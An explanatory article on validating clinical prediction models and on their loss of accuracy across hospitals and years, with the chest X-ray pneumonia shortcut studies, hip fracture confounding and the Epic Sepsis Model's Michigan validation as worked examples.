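# When clinical prediction models fail at new hospitals and in later years

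## How prediction models are validated, and what a random split assumes

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's data. The outcome may already be present, such as cancer in a tumour that surgeons have yet to remove, or may occur later, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. The data can be a few entries in a chart (age, blood pressure, family history), years of electronic records, or an image. Many models are regression equations, which weight each predictor and add up the results. Others are neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list deterioration, complications, recurrence, admission to hospital and death among the outcomes that such models predict. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation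 of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of COVID-19, and add that very few models of any kind have entered routine practice.

Hospitals usually turn a model's score into a decision by setting a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. At the commonly recommended threshold, women with a risk of 10% or more are candidates for advanced surgery and the rest for a conservative operation. Surgeons who adopt this threshold accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the range of reasonable thresholds at 5% to 40%.

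*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a similar scenario in intensive care, where doctors manage patients differently if their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, exceeds 10% four hours after admission. Cutoffs can also be based on rank. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* evaluates a US Veterans Affairs risk score at its 90th percentile, which selects the top tenth of patients regardless of their predicted probabilities. A rank cutoff requires only that the model order patients correctly, but the 10% cutoff requires that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis.

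### Random split, later period, other hospital

The easiest way to test a prediction model is to use data the developers already have. In a random split, they divide one dataset by chance, train the model on the larger part and measure its performance on the rest, so the training and test patients come from the same hospitals and the same years. This is one form of internal validation, which means testing on held-out patients from the source that supplied the training data. Other forms include cross-validation and bootstrapping, which reuse the same patients many times for training and testing. Collins and colleagues prefer those two because a split wastes data, but all three methods use patients from a single source. Collins and colleagues also object to calling the two parts of a split "independent", because both come from one dataset even though they share no patients.

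Temporal validation tests the model on patients treated later than those it was trained on. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, researchers trained models on 6,166 treatment cycles from January 2019 to December 2022 and tested them on 1,607 cycles from January 2023 to June 2024. A test like this can pick up the effects of new treatments and changing referrals. But if the later patients come from the same hospital, much of the equipment and many of the recording habits will be the same. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes temporal validation as a weak form of validation.

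External validation tests the model at a different hospital or health system. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the model must be applied as originally specified, without refitting, because refitting would produce a different model and leave the original untested.

Many authors count temporal validation as external, so a model described as "externally validated" may not have been tested at another hospital. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, found 103 models, of which 43 had some internal validation and 12 had validation their developers called external. For nine of those 12, the new patients came from the same centre in a different period. Only three models were tested on an independent sample of patients, and no outside team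 had tested any of them. Random splits are common. Of the 62 studies covered by *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a systematic review, 25 used a split sample for internal validation, more than used any other method.

### Measuring ranking, alerts and probabilities

The most common single figure is the AUC, also known as the AUROC, the c statistic or the C index. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. If three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.4 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs. The patient with the disease scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. No fixed value counts as good. Riley and colleagues remark that 0.8 may be high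 in a field with strong predictors, and 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder. The AUC also depends on the mix of patients, because people who resemble one another are harder to rank.

The AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. Dividing all its predicted probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

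At that threshold the 894 women fell into four groups.

| Predicted risk | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct (414 of 578, or 72%). A doctor looking at an alert wants to know the PPV, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 50 of 1,000 women had a malignant tumour, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 48 of the 50 and about 339 of the 950 others, and the PPV would drop to 12%.

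Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. Two numbers summarise calibration, and both come from a regression of the actual outcomes on the log odds of the predictions. One is the calibration intercept, which is ideally 0, positive if the predicted risks are too low overall, and negative if they are too high. ADNEX ranked the 894 women by risk very well, but its intercept was 0.81. If the spread of the predicted risks was right, the actual odds were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% meant an actual risk of roughly 20%.

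The calibration slope measures the spread of the predicted risks and is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04. Taken alone, a slope of 0.63 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 80%, and a predicted risk of 10% to about 20%. An intercept of −1.04 alone would mean that a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 26%.

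These errors change who gets treated. In the same article, two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, had almost equal AUCs (0.771 and 0.776) in a test on two million patients. At a 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the Framingham version, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206. Internal validation is unlikely to detect this kind of error because the average predicted risk will match the event rate at the data's source. An intercept far from 0 typically appears only when the model is tested on patients from elsewhere.

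### What the guarantee covers

A random split does support a real mathematical guarantee. Take a finished model with a fixed threshold and n test patients. Score each patient 1 if the model classifies them wrongly and 0 if it is right. The average of these scores is the measured error. The true error is the probability that the model misclassifies a new patient drawn from the distribution that produced the test patients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

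|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that misclassifies 8% of 10,000 test patients therefore has a true error between about 6.6% and 9.4%. With 1,000 patients, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving any margin takes four times as many patients.

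The result is appealing because it requires little information about the model. The margin is the same for a neural network with millions of weights as for a score that a nurse can add up by hand. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses the result to set a lower bound on the accuracy of image classifiers. Such a guarantee is a certificate, meaning a statement that a model's error on new cases lies within a given bound, with a given confidence and under stated assumptions.

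For sensitivity, the n in the formula is the number of test patients with the outcome, because sensitivity is an average over only those patients. If 2% of 10,000 test patients have the outcome, n is 200 and the margin is 9.6 points. The margin for the AUC has to be derived differently, because the AUC averages over pairs of patients, and pairs that share a patient are not independent.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, names two assumptions behind the bound and warns that the results are not valid without them. The first is that the test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so ten scans of one patient do not count as ten draws. The second is that the new cases come from that same distribution. Together these make up the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. The proof uses independence to split the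 expectation of a product into a product of expectations, one for each patient.

A further condition is that developers do not use the test patients to choose the model. If they try 100 models on the same 10,000 patients and keep the best, the 2/δ in the formula becomes 200/δ and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.0 points. That increase is modest, provided they disclose the selection. Collins and colleagues warn of a worse practice, splitting the data repeatedly until the result looks good, which the simple formula does not cover.

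For a hospital, the most important requirement is that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. The textbook explains this through exchangeability, which means that any new case could just as well have been in the test set in place of one that was. A random split ensures this for patients in the same dataset, because chance alone decides which of them are held out. For patients who arrive next year or at a hospital across the country, exchangeability has to be assumed, because they were not part of the split.

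A variant of the theorem applies to sampling without replacement. Suppose a hospital draws 10,000 records at random from a fixed archive that was not used to build the model, and tests the finished model on them. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the error over the whole archive. This requires no assumption about how patients got into the archive, because the guarantee relies only on the randomness of the draw. The theorem gives no margin for patients outside the archive.

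A model's "true error" is specific to the hospitals, years, machines and recording habits behind the test data. Adding test patients from the same source makes the estimate of that error more precise, but it does not give the error at another hospital.

### How the distribution can change

Write X for a patient's recorded inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

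P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y at validation and the joint distribution where the model is used. The joint distribution can be written as P(X)P(Y|X), which combines the mix of patients with the risk given their inputs. It can also be written as P(Y)P(X|Y), which combines how common the outcome is with the distribution of inputs among patients with and without it. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

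In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to older ones. Performance can change even though no patient's risk has changed. If a model misclassifies 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of those over 60, its overall error rate is 8% where a fifth of patients are over 60 and 14% where three-fifths are. How much performance suffers depends partly on the model. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates that a flexible model that has captured P(Y|X) well may still work on the new mix of patients, while a straight line that fitted only the old mix may not.

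In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. The disease becomes more or less common, while patients with and without it look as they did before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC then stay the same, but PPV, calibration and the overall error rate change. In the imagined group of women in which 5% of tumours are malignant, the same ADNEX model would misclassify 34% of patients, compared with 21% of the original 894. This 13-point increase is larger than the 4.5-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 894 patients.

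A change in prevalence is the easiest shift to correct. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%. The correction is right only if nothing but prevalence has changed, which was not the case for the Innsbruck patients. Coronary disease was more common among them than among the patients used to build the model (44% against 31%), so a change in prevalence alone would have made the predictions too low, but they were too high.

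Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same recorded inputs now correspond to a different risk. A better treatment can cause it, because patients with the same blood results then die less often. A new scanner can also cause it, because the same disease then produces a different image. This changes P(X|Y), and by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) generally changes too. Butler and colleagues list this second route separately. Strictly, prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), but multiplying the odds by a single factor corrects it. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that no such rescaling can correct.

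A change of outcome definition alters what Y means, so the model's score is compared with a different outcome even if the patients are the same and equally ill. For example, Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2 and changed the criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes changes like these as concept shift, and mathematically they do look the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats them separately as "annotation shift", which Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines as a change in the labels people assign given the same underlying state. The distinction is useful because the remedy differs,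 and if only the definition changed, the labels are the first thing to fix.

In machine-learning papers, "label shift" usually means prevalence shift, in which the labels keep their meaning and only their frequency changes, though to most readers the term would suggest that the labels changed their meaning. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" among the other names for prevalence shift. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* uses "label-shift" differently, for a training method that marks a patient's records as septic from six hours before the clinical diagnosis. The terms "prevalence shift" and "change of outcome definition" avoid the confusion. Covariate shift has no settled meaning either, since *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction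 Models* defines it without requiring that P(Y|X) stay fixed.

Real changes seldom fit just one of these categories. Butler and colleagues think that several factors usually shift at once in healthcare, and they point out that one statistical pattern can have several causes. In their invented example, a sepsis model loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the inputs are distributed differently. Investigators treat this as covariate shift and give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, which barely helps. The inputs differ because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the investigators should have recalibrated the measurements.

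The definitions identify which part of the distribution has changed, and sometimes indicate which repair to try, but they don't measure how much performance changes as a result. For 10,000 patients from the same distribution, the corresponding figure is 1.4 percentage points.

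## Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

By 2018, several neural networks had performed well on held-out X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but there was little evidence of how they performed elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had tested such a network on another hospital's images. They did so in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

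At NIH and Mount Sinai, the researchers put 70% of patients in a training set, 10% in a tuning set and 20% in a test set. They used the tuning set to decide when to stop training. They split by patient because the average NIH patient had between three and four X-rays, and splitting by image would have put X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets. They kept all the Indiana images for external validation.

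The model was a DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network with about seven million adjustable weights. The researchers started with weights learned from everyday photographs, then retrained the network on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both.

### Three losses in five comparisons

The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

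| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

External AUC was significantly lower than internal AUC in three of five comparisons. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 internally to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the pooled network's fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks also had lower AUCs at Indiana than at their own hospitals, but the differences were not significant.

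Those two results are weak evidence that performance held, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network there is 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough to include a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

The losses between NIH and Mount Sinai have stronger statistical support but are harder to interpret, because the sites differed in how they labelled images and in which patients they X-rayed. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand. NIH used a rule-based program to extract diagnoses from reports. At Mount Sinai the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. That program counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines at the bedsides of people too ill to go to the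 radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana set was an outpatient. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from differences in how pneumonia was defined, and some from differences in the patients.

Zech and colleagues also calculated how the pooled network's drop in performance would affect screening. They set the threshold separately on each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. It then correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test set but only 23% at Indiana, where about 99 of every 100 X-rays it flagged were false alarms. A hospital that kept the original threshold could get even worse results, because the predicted probabilities were also unreliable at other hospitals. Calibration slopes across the study's comparisons ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal.

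### An AUC of 0.86 from the hospital's name

The pooled network scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images that make up that set. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%).

The published counts are enough to calculate the AUC of a model that uses only the hospital where an X-ray was taken and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image.

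| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Total | 15,868 | 138,648 |

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the images with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, the chance that the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The model ranks all of these pairs correctly. The chance that both images come from the same hospital is 0.252, and these pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857.

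Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on their test images after outside reviewers had seen the first analysis, and reported 0.861 (interval 0.855 to 0.866). This differs slightly from the calculated value because of which patients were drawn for the test set. The published predictive values imply that about 36% of Mount Sinai's test images showed pneumonia, and the calculation gives 0.860 with that figure.

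The same arithmetic explains the 0.931. Only about a quarter of the pairs in the pooled test set compare two images from one hospital, and the network ranked roughly 79% of those correctly, so it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Some of those pairs would have been easy anyway, perhaps because bedside patients at Mount Sinai looked sicker. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the two hospitals' rates differed, yet by the same calculation it ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, and the NIH network ranked about 79% correctly.

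At Indiana every pair of patients comes from one hospital system, so 0.815 should be compared with the internal AUCs of 0.733 and 0.805. By that comparison, the pooled network did no worse at Indiana. Its estimated AUC there was also higher than those of the two single-hospital networks, though 39 cases are too few to be sure of the order. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly reflects how poorly the internal figure predicted performance at a new hospital. The random split gave a sound estimate for a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai patients, but a doctor choosing between patients at one hospital never sees that mixture.

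### How a network comes to use the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the pixels. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It was slightly less accurate for Indiana, with 737 of 771 correct.

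Part of the signal came from the small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, because the tokens differed between hospitals. Cropping them out would not have removed the whole signal. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress images.

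Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predicted probabilities closer to the labels. The network can get much closer by predicting about 34% for any image that looks like it came from Mount Sinai and about 1% for any that looks like it came from NIH, without using any information about the lungs. A random split preserves the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospital systems in the test set, so these predictions also raise the measured accuracy. Images from a third hospital still contain the features that separated NIH from Mount Sinai, but those features are no longer related to who has pneumonia.

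This account applies only to the pooled network. A network trained only at NIH cannot use the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia, because all its training images come from one hospital. Its drop in performance at Mount Sinai needs another explanation. It may have learned shortcuts from differences within NIH. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were also different, 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they inspected the X-rays by eye.

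### Five cohorts that differ in one respect

A network can recognise the hospital an X-ray came from, but the pneumonia network may not have used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The researchers varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a new network on each cohort. The values in the column for the hospital alone come from applying the calculation above to each cohort's rates.

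| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and Indiana AUCs were almost the same. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell.

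The five cohorts provide stronger evidence than the comparisons between hospitals. NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana differ in their patients, scanners, labels and number of images, and any of these differences might explain a lower AUC. The five cohorts share the same hospitals, labelling methods, sample size and overall pneumonia rate, so the higher internal AUCs must come from the link between hospital and pneumonia.

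There is weaker evidence that the shortcut also made the networks worse at Indiana. The Indiana AUCs are based on the same 39 cases, and the interval for the most extreme cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819). Nearly all the pneumonia images in the extreme cohorts also came from a single hospital, and that lack of variety alone may have made the networks worse.

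### Hip fractures in matched patients

Several of the same researchers next looked for shortcuts within one health system, Mount Sinai. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks given the same images could also predict the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (AUC 0.79).

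Such details of care predict fractures because staff treat patients differently when they suspect a fracture. A model using department, scanner, order priority and similar variables, without any image, reached an AUC of 0.89, higher than the network's. Adding the image did not improve it.

The researchers tested how much of the 0.78 came from the fracture itself by keeping the network unchanged and altering the test set. They paired the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with X-rays that did not, then repeated the pairing with closer matches each time. If a fracture patient and the matched control have the same age, symptoms and scanner, the network can't use any of these to tell them apart.

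| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner and other care variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance (interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

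Matching can also lower performance because the images it selects are harder to classify. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. Models did worse among patients with a high prior probability, and the researchers regard those images as intrinsically harder to classify. This could explain some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67. It is a less convincing explanation for a fall to chance, since a network that could detect fractures should still find some.

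The hip network was also weak. It had only 572 training images with a fracture, it processed images at 299 by 299 pixels, and the researchers adjusted only a simple final layer on top of features learned from photographs. They repeated the matching on a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues had built in Australia with about twice as many training examples, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network cropped each image to the hip joint and then processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result suggests that reliance on shortcuts is avoidable.

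Badgeley and colleagues note that a shortcut can mislead a doctor even where it still predicts well. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the network's score as separate evidence, even though the score already reflects the fall. In their simulation, combining the network's output with patient details as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both together reached 0.86.

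External validation can miss shortcuts of this kind, because some exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who tested a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images. The model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was visible but 0.770 when there was no drain, as in patients whose collapsed lung may not have been found yet.

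### Chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks can still identify where a chest X-ray comes from. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained one to identify which of four public collections an image came from: NIH, Stanford, a Boston hospital or a Spanish one. It was correct for at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and 89.7% of Stanford's. All the X-rays were taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand, so the network could not rely on the difference between bedside and standard views.

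*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a predictor for a childhood pneumonia benchmark that used file size, image dimensions and compression settings, but no pixels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images and 0.496, about chance, on the benchmark's official test images. The two classes of training images had evidently been processed differently. Pooling the images and splitting them at random would carry that difference into the test set, much as pooling the NIH and Mount Sinai images did.

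Evidence on the loss of performance at new hospitals is much less consistent. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of their four collections and tested them on the other three, averaging the AUC over six labels that included pneumonia. The average AUC of a DenseNet-161 trained on NIH images fell from 0.921 on NIH images to 0.723 on images from Spain, 0.652 on those from Boston and 0.516 on those from Stanford. These losses are far larger than those reported in 2018, and no design consistently avoided them.

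A year later, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported almost no such collapse. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images, as the 2018 study had. They also trained a vision transformer, a newer design. At Stanford, the DenseNet's average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, its average over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The transformer showed the same pattern.

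Differences in labelling probably explain part of the disagreement. Panels of three or five radiologists labelled the external images that Chapagai and colleagues used, and they attribute the rise in Hanoi to these labels being cleaner than NIH's. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Its pneumonia model, trained on NIH labels, scored 0.59 on held-out NIH images and 0.80 at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan, by contrast, scored their networks against labels that software had extracted from reports. When they asked two radiologists to check 20 of Stanford's pneumonia labels, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%.

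Bad labels cannot fully explain these results, though. A DenseNet-161 trained on Stanford's images reached 0.848 against those same labels, while one trained in Boston, where the same software had done the labelling, scored 0.501 at Stanford. Something in the Stanford images predicts the Stanford labels but does not help a network trained elsewhere. A shortcut would have this effect, but differences in image processing could too. Two similar networks trained at Stanford also performed very differently in Spain, scoring 0.880 and 0.543. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed throughout, so their near-chance results are better evidence of how badly a transfer can go than of the usual loss in performance. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* is closer to the milder results, reporting little change on unseen images from US veterans for 13 of 14 labels.

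The two larger studies trained each diagnostic network on a single collection, so they did not repeat the 2018 test of pooling. All the images in a collection came from the same hospital, so a network could not use the hospital to predict disease. The near-perfect recognition of hospitals therefore does not explain the losses that Rafferty and Rajan measured. Chapagai and colleagues report good rankings, but a network trained on several hospitals with different disease rates could still learn the shortcut.

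Thresholds often failed at new hospitals even when the model still ranked images well. Chapagai and colleagues chose thresholds on NIH images and applied them unchanged elsewhere. At NIH, the DenseNet caught 42% of the X-rays with pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, it still ranked such X-rays well, with an AUC of 0.83, but flagged only one of 121. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction, did little to help spot errors. The highlighted areas were usually as concentrated on the chest for wrong flags as for correct ones. The researchers also fitted an error detector on NIH images using the network's own confidence, and adding the heatmap information never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. When they refitted the detector on labelled images from the new hospital, the heatmaps became more useful for catching missed findings, raising the AUC at Stanford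 by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, but they still did not help catch wrong flags.

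## The first Epic Sepsis Model

The chest X-ray networks were research models, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when independent researchers first measured its accuracy. Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. The model runs inside that software and is meant to warn staff early that a patient is developing sepsis.

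In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It develops in 1.7 million American adults each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Common signs such as fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count also occur in other illnesses. No single test confirms the diagnosis, so anyone who builds or evaluates a sepsis model has to decide which past patients count as cases. They can select patients with a billing code for sepsis, or search the records for clinical criteria, such as signs of inflammation and of a failing organ within a few hours of each other. The two methods pick out different patients, and a billing code does not show when the sepsis began.

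*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression whose score, from 0 to 100, is meant as the percentage probability of sepsis. The penalty keeps the predictors' weights small during training, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The inputs are demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The weights were then fixed. Epic released a second version in November 2022 for training on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different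 Sepsis Definitions*.

Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. This range is a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and Epic gave no central estimate (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

### 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They evaluated its scores for 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. None of the model's training data came from Michigan. A stay counted as sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation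 and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the difference from Epic's figures.

The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. The published counts give this table.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
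| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while generating alerts on 18% of all stays. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff who re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

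Many of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model caught did not need the warning. Doctors had given 660 of them antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. About 60% of the 1,709 whom the model missed also got antibiotics in time. These counts imply that the model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients who got antibiotics in time, but only about 21% of those who did not, the group that an early warning system is meant to help.

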